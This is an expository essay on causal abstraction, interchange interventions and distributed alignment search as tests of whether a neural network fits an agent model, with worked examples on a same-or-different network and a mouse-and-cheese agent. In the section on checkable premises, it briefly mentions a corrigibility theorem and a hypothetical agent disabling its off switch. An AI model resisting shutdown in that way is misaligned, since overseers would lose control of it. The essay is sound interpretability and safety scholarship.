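# Causal abstraction as a test of whether a neural network fits an abstract agent model

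## Theorems about agents and the premise that links them to a network

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed description of a system and a simpler one. It holds when changing part of the detailed system has the effect that the simpler description predicts for the corresponding change. Researchers have applied the idea to weather patterns, human brains and, increasingly, artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many small numerical units ("neurons") whose connection strengths are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Researchers can inspect every step of a network's arithmetic, but there is too much of it for anyone to tell what the network is doing just by reading it. Causal abstraction lets them test a proposed simpler account against the network itself.

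One such account is that the network is an agent. Decision theory, game theory and research on AI safety contain many theorems about agents, and each assumes an agent model, a formal description of what an agent is. A common one is a system that picks the action with the highest expected utility. To draw a conclusion about a particular network from such a theorem, one has to argue like this:

1. Every system that fits agent model M has property P.
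2. Network N fits agent model M.
3. So N has property P.

Mathematicians prove the theorem in line 1. Line 2, the bridging premise, is a claim about the particular network N, and further work on line 1 does not support it. If the bridging premise is false, the theorem is still true but does not apply to N.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a founding result of decision theory, is a good example. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, then some utility function exists such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of the theorem and presents the result as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment. The proof makes line 1 about as certain as it can be, but it doesn't show whether a given language model has preferences between gambles or whether any such preferences satisfy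 the axioms.

### What a proof checker leaves open

The checker in that case was Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small trusted program, verifies each step of a proof. Machine-checked proof is no longer practical only for specialists. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

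Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement matches what somebody meant by it. *AIProver* (2026), which covers automatic translation of mathematical prose into Lean, explains that Lean certifies that the formal text is well formed and that the proof has no gaps, but that a judge is needed to decide whether the formal theorem matches the original. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) assigns this job to human experts, on the ground that no general automatic check exists. Commercial verifiers face the same problem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and they think the bottleneck has moved from proving to modelling.

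Even if the Lean statement of a theorem about agents captures the theorist's intention perfectly, a wider gap remains between the theorem and the network, because somebody still has to show that the network is the kind of thing the statement describes.

A claim about a trained network can in principle be as exact as a claim about a polynomial, because the network is a finite list of numbers together with a recipe for using them. "This firm maximises profit", by contrast, is a claim about a messy object that nobody can write down. But none of the network's numbers are labelled "belief" or "utility", so we still need a mapping between the numbers and these terms.

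### Causal models, and why a network is one

The first step in mapping an agent model to a network is to describe both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for example by fixing its value, and recomputes everything downstream.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a very small example of a causal model. X is a digit from 0 to 9, and its rule sets it to 0. Y is true if X is greater than 5. Without intervention, X is 0 and Y is false. Fixing X at 7 makes Y true. Fixing Y at true leaves X at 0, because X does not depend on Y. An intervention can also replace a variable's rule. If the new rule makes Y true when X is at most 5, Y becomes true and X stays at 0. The causal model specifies the effect of each of these interventions, which nobody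 could work out from a table of which values of X and Y tend to occur together.

A neural network already has this form. Its variables are the activations, the numbers its neurons put out on a given input. In a simple network each neuron's rule is to multiply the activations of the previous layer by fixed weights, add up the results, and apply some simple function, such as replacing negative totals by zero. Feeding the network an input is itself an intervention, on the variables in the first layer. No idealisation comes in at this point; the rules are the program. Anyone who holds the weights can record every activation, overwrite any of them, and run the rest of the computation again. Geiger and colleagues stress the contrast with weather, brains and economies, where measuring the small-scale variables is hard and setting them at will is mostly impossible. (The advantage belongs to whoever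 holds the weights. A customer who reaches a commercial model through a web interface sees inputs and outputs only.)

### An agent as a causal model

The agent model needs the same treatment. Consider a toy agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with four variables:

- an observation, the forecast, which is either "cloudy" or "storm";
- a belief *b*, the probability of rain, which is 0.1 after "cloudy" and 0.7 after "storm";
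- a stored utility, here the cost *w* of getting wet, set at 5;
- a decision, which compares the expected cost of leaving the umbrella at home, *b* × *w*, with the nuisance of carrying it, which costs 1, and takes the cheaper option.

When the forecast is "cloudy", the agent compares 0.5 with 1 and leaves the umbrella. When it is "storm", the agent compares 3.5 with 1 and carries the umbrella. The model also predicts what happens under interventions that no forecast would bring about. If the forecast stays at "cloudy" but the belief is set to 0.7, the agent carries the umbrella. If the forecast stays at "storm" but the cost of getting wet is set to 1, the agent leaves the umbrella behind, since 0.7 is less than 1.

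A device with a two-line lookup table that maps "cloudy" to "leave" and "storm" to "carry" behaves exactly as the agent does on every possible input. But it has no belief to raise and no cost to lower, so the predictions about those interventions don't apply to it.

Theorists often draw agents slightly differently. In a causal game, the formalism used in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), each variable is a chance, decision or utility variable, and arrows into a decision mark the information available when the agent makes it. Utility lies downstream of the decision, as the payoff it leads to, and the decision has no fixed rule until the agent picks one. Adding the chosen rule turns the game into an ordinary causal model. Kenton and colleagues, whose own definition of an agent depends on how a system adapts, complain that modellers often assume such a model without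 much justification, which amounts to assuming the bridging premise.

### Swapping activations between runs

If a network and an agent model are both expressed as causal models, one can intervene on both and check whether the effects agree. The agent model is the high-level model, or proposed simple description, and the network is the low-level model. The basic tool is the interchange intervention, in which one runs the network on one input (the base) while setting some of its internal variables to the values they take on another input (the source).

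A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains causal abstraction with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores that subtotal in a particular place, and then adds the third. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the network outputs 9. For 4, 5 and 6, the stored subtotal should be 4 + 5 = 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activations at that place from the second run into the first will change the first run's output to 9 + 5 = 14. If the place instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the output will be 1 + 11 = 12, and if it plays no part in the calculation, the output will stay at 9. A single swap can therefore distinguish between hypotheses that fit the network's ordinary behaviour equally well.

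Every swapped-in value is one the network produces on some real input. Geiger (2023) points out in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* that this distinguishes the method from nudging or jittering activations, which can push a network into states it never otherwise enters.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested swaps on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If 93 of 100 swaps in the adding network produce the predicted sum, its IIA is 0.93. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab post cites networks with perfect task accuracy but imperfect IIA, because they had learned good solutions other than the hypothesised one.

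So far the subtotal has had a place of its own, but a quantity is often spread over several neurons, each of which also carries part of something else. Testing for such a quantity requires an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that parts of the result can line up with high-level variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two middle neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20°, so each carries part of both. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), swapping only the first input in the high-level model gives (1, 1), so the predicted output is 1. Swapping the first neuron's raw activation leaves both neurons at about 0.94, and the network outputs 0 because its final rule computes 1.77 where it needs exactly 2. With an alignment map that rotates the activations back by 20° before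 the first coordinate is swapped, then forward again afterward, the same network outputs 1, as predicted.

### Premises about behaviour and premises about structure

Some theorems about agents assume only that the agent performs well, so they don't need a dictionary. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is how far the agent falls short of what the best possible agent would achieve in its place.

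Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. The premise is that for every such goal its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. The conclusion is that anyone with access to the agent's policy, the rule that takes it from histories and goals to actions, can recover the probability *P* of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

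$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an agent achieves goals of depth 51 at 80 per cent of the best possible success rate, the probability of a fifty-fifty transition can be estimated from its choices to within about 0.11. In the proof, the agent is given either-or goals, and its choices show which option is likelier to succeed, so the estimate requires no information about the agent's neurons.

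That makes the premise easier to test, but testing it is still not trivial. The premise covers every goal up to the given depth, although the proof needs only a small subset of them. In the theorem's accompanying experiments, with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the premise was strictly false for all of them. The recovered transition probabilities were still accurate on average, which suggests that the theorem's conclusion can hold approximately even when the premise is false, but the premise still needs to be checked.

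Related results vary the premise. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assumes low regret when the environment shifts and obtains an approximate causal model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the requirements that the agent see everything and act deterministically. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) derives belief-like memory from low average regret. Richens and colleagues show that the policy encodes enough information to reconstruct a world model, but they say plainly that this does not show the agent using one to plan. Combining a behavioural test with such results therefore does not establish the internal structure that a further theorem requires.

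Utility is no easier to infer from behaviour. Theorems in the tradition of von Neumann and Morgenstern show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts *as if* it were maximising expected utility. Richens and colleagues point out that one may be able to fit a utility function and beliefs even to a policy that picks actions at random. In that case the utility function is part of the analyst's description and doesn't correspond to anything in the system.

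Other theorems do depend on what is inside the system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies corrigibility, roughly an agent's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five separate utility functions, for deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, weighted so that the safety terms take priority over the task when they conflict. For a single round of interaction, the theorem bounds the probability of a safety failure by a constant times (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). The term ε_ctrl measures how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best available choices. The term ε_model is the largest gap between the true utility and the agent's learned version of it, which presupposes that the learned version exists and that someone can locate and read it. An engineer who builds the five functions as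 separate components knows where they are, but in a network trained as a whole on a single reward, someone would first have to find them or show that they are there.

Richens and colleagues object that requiring an agent to respond coherently when someone edits its internal world model comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model to begin with. This is a fair objection to assuming the coherence, but it has much less force against someone who measures the coherence on each swap and could find it missing.

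### What a checkable premise has to specify

The claim that a network is an expected-utility maximiser is too loose for an experiment to refute unless the person making it specifies five things in advance.

1. The high-level model: its variables, their possible values and the rule for each. "It has beliefs and goals" will not do, whereas the umbrella model with its threshold will. The model also has to be the one the theorem assumes, not a convenient relative of it.

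2. The map: which activations, after what re-expression, correspond to which variable. If a search procedure found the map, the premise should state what kinds of map the search allowed.

3. The set of interventions. Interchange interventions use only values that arise on real inputs, and this has an awkward consequence for utilities. If the cost of getting wet is 5 on every input, swapping it between runs replaces 5 with 5 and tests nothing. One needs inputs on which the stored utility differs, or some other kind of intervention. The mix of swaps matters as well. Suppose the model predicts no change of decision on nine out of ten of the tested swaps. A component that does nothing whatever would then score an IIA of 0.9, provided the network gets the ordinary inputs right.

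4. The input domain: the inputs, and for systems that act over time the number of steps, for which the claim should hold. Time makes a difference of principle. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary agent that an adversary has modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, but that the question becomes decidable over a finite horizon.

5. The tolerated error. In the graded version of causal abstraction that Geiger and colleagues define, one picks a measure of how far the two models' results differ, a probability distribution over interventions, a statistic such as the mean, and a cutoff. An older definition, which they attribute to Beckers and colleagues, takes the largest discrepancy instead of an average. The theorem decides which of these is any use. The term ε_model in the corrigibility bound is a maximum over all histories, so nobody can substitute an IIA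 of 0.99, an average over sampled swaps, for it: the one swap in a hundred that fails may be the one in which the agent disables its off switch.

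## A small network that implements a same-or-different test exactly

A claim that a neural network fits an abstract model is easiest to assess when the fit is exact and the network is small enough to check by hand. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe such a network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The network is not an agent. It has thirteen variables and solves a task called hierarchical equality. Given two pairs of objects, it decides whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. Two circles and two stars get a "yes" because both pairs match. A circle with a star and a square with a triangle also get a "yes" because neither pair matches. Two circles and a square with a triangle get a "no" because only the first pair matches.

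The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of this task in 1983 as a test of abstract reasoning. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons have not. Some researchers concluded that the task requires a system that works with symbols, and doubted that neural networks could generalise on it in the right way.

An obvious procedure for the task serves as the high-level model. It has seven variables:

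- four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each 0 or 1;
- *B*₁, which is 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise;
- *B*₂, which does the same for *A*₃ and *A*₄;
- the answer *C*, which is 1 ("yes") if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise.

The network has four inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄, a first hidden layer of four neurons *h*₁ to *h*₄, a second hidden layer of four neurons *g*₁ to *g*₄, and one output *y*. Every neuron replaces a negative total by zero, an operation called ReLU. With the weights written in, the rules are:

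$$\begin{aligned}
h_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), & h_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\\
h_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4), & h_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3),\\
g_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4), & g_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),\\
g_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2), & g_4&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3+h_4),\\
y&=\mathrm{ReLU}(g_1+g_2-0.99\,g_3-0.99\,g_4). & &
\end{aligned}$$

At most one of *h*₁ and *h*₂ is positive, and their sum is the size of the difference within the first pair, which we can call *a*. In the same way *h*₃ and *h*₄ add up to *b*, the difference within the second pair. The second layer then computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), *a* and *b*. The first two of these add up to the gap between *a* and *b*, and the output is

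$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b|-0.99\,(a+b)\big).$$

An output of 0 counts as "yes" and a positive output as "no". With inputs of 0 and 1 there are only four cases.

| *a* | *b* | Total before ReLU | Output *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The two weights of size 0.99 must be negative. If both were +0.99, the network would output 1.98 when neither pair matches, which means "no" when the right answer is "yes". The output formula that Geiger and colleagues give for a larger network of the same design also has the minus signs. The weights must also be slightly less than 1 in size, because the gap between *a* and *b* can never exceed their sum, so weights of exactly −1 would make the output 0 on every input.

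### One swap, and then all of them

The proposed alignment pairs *B*₁ with the neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂. *B*₁ is 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 otherwise. The alignment pairs *B*₂ with *h*₃ and *h*₄ in the same way, and *C* with the output. Nothing in the high-level model corresponds to the second hidden layer.

In one example, the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second does not, so *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and the output is 0.01, which means "no". The source input's first pair is (1, 0), which gives *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0. Copying these two activations into the base run changes *a* to 1. The total becomes 0 − 1.98, and the output drops to 0, which means "yes". In the high-level model, the same swap changes *B*₁ from 1 to 0. *B*₂ is already 0, so *C* becomes 1, which also means "yes".

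During that swap, the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are still equal, but *h*₁ and *h*₂ hold the pattern for a mismatch. The possibility of this kind of error is one of Geiger, Harding and Icard's three conditions for calling an internal state a representation. The other two are that the state carries information about the thing represented and that the system uses this information in the task. The belief in the umbrella model meets all three, because setting it to 0.7 under a "cloudy" forecast makes it wrong and changes what the agent does.

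Every possible swap can be checked here, which matters because a single successful swap proves little. The later layers depend on the first hidden layer only through *a* and *b*, each of which is 0 or 1 when the inputs are binary. Any swap therefore gives one of the four rows of the table, and in all four the network's answer is the one the high-level model predicts. This covers the 256 combinations of a base and a source for *B*₁, the 256 for *B*₂, and the 4,096 combinations in which the two variables take their values from two different sources, so the IIA is exactly 1. In the larger version by Geiger and colleagues, each object is one of three shapes, encoded as a pair of numbers. That network has 81 possible inputs and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, and they check the match with a program.

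Swapping in the wrong place gives a different result. The neuron *g*₃ in the second hidden layer equals *a* on every input, so someone who only read the activations could always tell from it whether the first pair differs. Suppose the base is (1, 0, 0, 1), where neither pair matches, and the source has a matching first pair, so the swap changes *g*₃ from 1 to 0. The high-level model predicts "no", but the network still outputs 0, a "yes", because *g*₁ and *g*₂ were computed from the old value of *a*. Over all combinations of base and source, aligning *B*₁ with *g*₃ gives an IIA of 0.625. This figure is inflated because half of the swaps replace *a* with the value it already had and succeed automatically. Of the swaps that change it, only one in four gives the predicted answer.

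### The formal condition

The general definition compares two ways of getting from an intervention on the network to a state of the high-level model. One can perform the intervention, run the network and translate the resulting state. Or one can translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model. Let *L* be the low-level model, *H* the high-level model and *i* an intervention on *L*. A function τ translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and a function ω translates interventions. *H* is an *exact transformation* of *L* if

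$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention *i* in a chosen set. In the swap above, *i* feeds in (1, 1, 0, 1) and fixes *h*₁ at 1 and *h*₂ at 0. Running the network produces thirteen numbers, which τ turns into the seven values (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1): the four inputs, then *B*₁ = 0, *B*₂ = 0 and *C* = 1. The translated intervention feeds the same inputs into the high-level model and fixes *B*₁ at 0. Running that model gives the same seven values. The condition requires agreement on every high-level variable, whereas IIA counts agreement on the output only.

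In *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), Geiger, Potts and Icard trace this definition to Rubenstein and colleagues, who introduced exact transformations in 2017. The definition leaves a lot of freedom in choosing τ and ω. In 2019 Beckers and Halpern added a series of restrictions, the last of which gives *constructive abstraction*. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, the groups do not overlap, and a separate map turns the state of each group into a value of its high-level variable. These maps determine τ and ω. The idea of grouping variables in this way goes back at least to Iwasaki and Simon in 1994.

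Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any such alignment, and the small network's alignment needs all three. The first drops the variables with no high-level counterpart, here the second hidden layer. The second merges the variables in each group, so that *h*₁ and *h*₂ become a single variable with the possible values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third merges values, here by treating (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike as "different". This discards information about which input was larger, but the high-level model doesn't need it.

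Not every grouping works. Suppose we align *B*₁ with *h*₁ alone. The activation of *h*₁ is 0 whether the first pair is (1, 1), which matches, or (0, 1), which does not. No map can turn that 0 into the right value of *B*₁ in both cases, so the abstraction fails even without a swap.

The maps must also leave some states untranslated. Setting both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 5 makes them equal, so by the simple rule "equal activations mean a match", *B*₁ should be 1. But the later layers use the sum of the two, so the effect is the same as a difference of 10. If the second pair differs by 1, the network outputs 0, a "yes", where the high-level model predicts a "no". No input can make both neurons positive, so this state never arises in ordinary use. Beckers and Halpern required each map to cover every state of its group. Geiger and colleagues relax this, and the example stays exact if the map for *B*₁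 covers only the three states that binary inputs produce. The exact match therefore holds for interchange interventions, but not for every value someone could write into the neurons.

### Translating before grouping

When the same neurons carry parts of several variables, an alignment map has to recode their values before grouping them, as the 20° rotation did earlier. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this recoding a *translation*. *H* is an *abstraction under translation* of *L* if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of *L*. Under the slogan "no computation without abstraction", they propose that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction under translation of the system.

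The condition is quite permissive. In another of their examples, *D*₁ records whether the first pair matches, *D*₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *D*₂. Nothing downstream depends on *D*₁, yet the circuit translates into the model with *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*. The translation keeps *D*₁ as *B*₁ and sets *B*₂ to 1 whenever *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. This works because the final answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs match or neither does, so comparing the answer with the first pair's result recovers the second pair's result.

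The drawback is that a simple intervention on the high-level model becomes a complicated one on the circuit. Setting *B*₁ to 1 requires fixing *D*₁ at 1 and replacing the rule for *D*₂ with one that checks only whether the second pair matches, which is closer to rebuilding part of the circuit than to changing a stored value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge a strong intuition that this circuit does not run the two-comparison procedure. They are still inclined to say that it does when the aim is to explain one fixed task, because the translation gives the correct result for every intervention. They want stricter limits on translations when the explanation has to predict behaviour on new inputs. One such limit is to allow only rotations and other linear recodings. Some limit is necessary, because if arbitrary nonlinear recodings are allowed, almost any network that solves a task counts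 as implementing any algorithm for it. Theorems about agents usually concern situations that nobody has tested yet, so a bridging premise needs the stricter reading.

### The inputs on which the match holds

So far the inputs have all been 0 or 1. The network can take any real numbers as input, and the high-level model extends naturally to them if *B*₁ is 1 whenever the first two numbers are equal. However, the network no longer matches the high-level model exactly on this wider domain. For the input (300, 0, 1, 0), the numbers differ within both pairs, so the answer should be "yes". But *a* is 300 and *b* is 1, so the network outputs 299 − 297.99 = 1.01, which means "no".

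According to the output formula, if neither pair matches, the network is wrong exactly when the larger of the two differences is more than 199 times the smaller. The abstraction is still perfect, and every swap still succeeds, if the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199. It fails if 200 is also allowed, because (200, 0, 1, 0) produces an output of 0.01. The thousands of swaps on binary inputs do not reveal this failure.

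Geiger, Harding and Icard define their high-level inputs as binary, so the failure does not contradict their result. But they raise the same issue about children. Suppose a child solves the task with pairs of shapes and faces, and a psychologist explains this with the two-comparison procedure. The child should then also solve it with pairs of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

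The input (300, 0, 1, 0) produces a visible error, but an explanation can be wrong even when every prediction on the permitted inputs is correct. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example. Its low-level model has two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂. An intermediate variable *X*₃ copies *X*₁, and the output *X*₅ copies *X*₃, so *X*₂ has no influence on the output. Only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are permitted.

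The high-level model is a chain in which *Y*₂ copies *Y*₁ and *Y*₃ copies *Y*₂. The post aligns *Y*₂ with *X*₃ and *Y*₃ with *X*₅, as expected, but aligns *Y*₁ with *X*₂, the input that does nothing. All the tests still succeed, since the corresponding values agree on both inputs, and setting *Y*₂ to 1 on the input (0, 0) changes the output to 1 in both models. The formal definition therefore counts this as a valid abstraction, although it identifies the wrong input as the cause of the output. The mistake would show only on an input such as (1, 0), where the high-level model predicts 0 and the low-level model gives 1.

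One commenter points out that such dependence on the inputs is unavoidable. For any abstraction that is valid on a finite set of inputs, one can construct another low-level model that behaves identically on that set but breaks the abstraction on one additional input. The post's author agrees and finds this unsurprising, but objects that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the two permitted inputs. Another commenter would accept explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, because networks do learn mechanisms that work in typical cases and fail on contrived ones. But this commenter wants the restriction written into the explanation, here as the condition *x*₁ = *x*₂. The author answers that this condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation good.

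The author is right, but in practice anyone who can set the two inputs separately can expose the mistake with a single run on (1, 0). The hard part is realising which inputs to separate. If a researcher tested an umbrella-carrying network only on days when the forecast and the barometer agreed, they could not tell from a perfect IIA which of the two the network's belief about rain depended on.

### Finding the variables in a trained network

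The hand-chosen weights above give each high-level variable its own neurons, but training doesn't guarantee this. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary feedforward network to solve hierarchical equality perfectly, then searched it for *B*₁ and *B*₂. They found no groups of neurons that matched the two variables, but they did find the variables after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

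Checking every possible grouping is already laborious in a small network. In a layer of 16 neurons, each neuron could belong to *B*₁, to *B*₂ or to neither, which makes about 43 million groupings, and there are infinitely many rotations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the rotation from examples:

1. Choose the high-level model, the layer to search, and the number of dimensions that each high-level variable will occupy.
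2. Start with some rotation *R* of the layer's activations. The first few rotated coordinates belong to *B*₁, the next few to *B*₂, and the rest to neither.
3. Pick a base input and a source input for each variable to be swapped. Perform the swap in the high-level model and record its answer as the target.
4. Make the same swap in the network, exchanging the variable's coordinates under the rotation *R*, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
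5. Compare the network's output with the target and adjust *R* slightly to reduce the discrepancy. This is gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, but here the network's own weights stay fixed and only the rotation changes.
6. Repeat with many bases and sources, and then measure the IIA of the final rotation.

The high-level model thus supplies the right answers for the search. The researcher still has to guess the number of dimensions in the first step and try several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a later variant, Boundless DAS, which replaces this manual search by learning a mask along with the rotation. The mask consists of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each rotated coordinate is swapped.

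DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100 per cent on hierarchical equality. The trained network therefore passed the same kind of test as the handmade one, even though its weights show no obvious structure.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also obtained 100 per cent on a language task. They further trained a pretrained language model on pairs of sentences that were identical except for one word, until it could judge perfectly whether the first sentence made the second true. The high-level model had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS found a perfect alignment for this variable. When the researchers examined the aligned part of the network more closely, however, they found that it stored separate representations of the two words rather than the relation between them. Every swap had succeeded because moving both words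 from one run to another moves their relation too.

In the equality network, they could not split the representation of "the first pair matches" into representations of the two objects, and they concluded that the network really does implement the two-comparison procedure. This distinction could matter a good deal for an agent model. A part of a network that passes every swap as "the belief that it will rain" might contain only a copy of the forecast, with the probability computed later in the network. Someone who wanted to check the belief would then be examining only the forecast.

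A DAS score also needs more caution than the hand calculation, because the search adjusts the rotation until swaps succeed. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that a variable found this way may exist only on the narrow range of inputs used in the search, and that more powerful search methods are more prone to such overfitting. Fresh inputs, preferably of a kind the search never used, provide a better test. Even then, an IIA of 100 per cent covers only the swaps tested, while the four-row table for the handmade network covers every swap possible with binary inputs.

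## A mouse in a grid: identifying an agent from how it adapts

The equality network matches its high-level model exactly, but that model contains no decisions or goals. To test a network against an agent model, a researcher also needs to know what makes one variable a decision and another a utility. Kenton and colleagues answer this question with a set of experiments, which they illustrate with the example of a mouse.

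The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can land on the right and find the cheese there, or slip to the left and find it there. Its probability of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. For a mouse that chooses left, it is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two success rates swap. Left also becomes the better choice if the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips.

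| Chance of landing as intended | Chance the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If *p* is the first probability and *q* the second, the success rate for going right exceeds that for going left by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). A mouse that finds out about a change in either number will switch to the left. A clockwork toy that always rolls right does as well as the mouse at first, but its success rate falls to 0.30 when the cheese moves.

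Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent if it would set a different price for customers who cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### Variables for the rules themselves

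In the ordinary causal model of the mouse, the decision *D* affects the position *X*, which affects the utility *U*. Intervening on these three variables doesn't reveal whether the mouse adapts. For example, if an experimenter moves the mouse to the right-hand square after it has chosen, this changes *X* but can't affect the choice.

A mechanised causal model adds a *mechanism variable* for each original variable, whose value is the rule that the original variable follows. The mouse's model then has six variables. The three new ones are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the probability that the cheese is on the right. Mechanism variables can affect each other. An arrow from the cheese probability to the decision rule means that changing the probability would change the rule. This arrow points against the order of events, since the mouse chooses before it finds out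 whether it gets the cheese.

Suppose the mouse plays the game many times and can learn from earlier rounds. An experimenter who changes the cheese probability in every round intervenes on a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt. The experimenter can then find the mouse's decision rule by watching many rounds after its behaviour has settled. Moving the cheese in only one round, after the mouse has finished learning, intervenes on an ordinary variable, and the mouse cannot adapt to it.

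### From experiments to decisions and utilities

The procedure for finding agents has four steps:

1. Take each pair of variables in turn, mechanisms included. Hold all the other variables fixed, vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow if the other responds. For the mouse, this gives arrows into the decision rule from both the ice and the cheese probability.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the first variable matters for its own sake or only for what follows from it. To test the position, make the utility independent of where the mouse lands. The mouse now has no reason to care about the ice, and its decision rule stops responding to it. The position was only a means to the cheese. Nothing in the model depends on the utility, so the arrow from the cheese probability survives this test.
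3. Check that the response happens because of the decision's consequences. Make the position independent of the mouse's choice, and the decision rule should stop responding to the cheese probability. An arrow that passes the tests in steps 2 and 3 is *terminal*.
4. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of it. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

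In the mouse example, this makes *D* a decision, *U* a utility and *X* neither. The procedure finds no agent in a chain of causes whose mechanisms do not depend on one another, and it finds two agents in a learning system with an actor and a critic.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. First, after every intervention on the mechanisms, each agent acts optimally in every situation, given what the other agents do. Second, an agent with several equally good rules always chooses among them in the same way, so it never switches without a reason. Third, only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them. Fourth, the experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule. Fifth, each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents.

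The first assumption limits how far the proof can support a bridging premise. The proof guarantees that if a system consists of perfectly rational agents, the experiments will identify their decision and utility variables. It doesn't cover a network that chooses well nine times out of ten. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds every decision but may mislabel other variables as decisions.

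The fifth assumption fails in assistance games, which matter for AI safety. In these games, a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, but only the human knows what it is. The procedure merges the robot and the human into a single agent. Its results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the mouse's model leaves out the utility, the procedure treats the mouse's position as the utility, as if the mouse wanted to be there for its own sake. If the model leaves out the decision, the procedure treats the position as a decision.

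### What happens when training stops

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will behave as before, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

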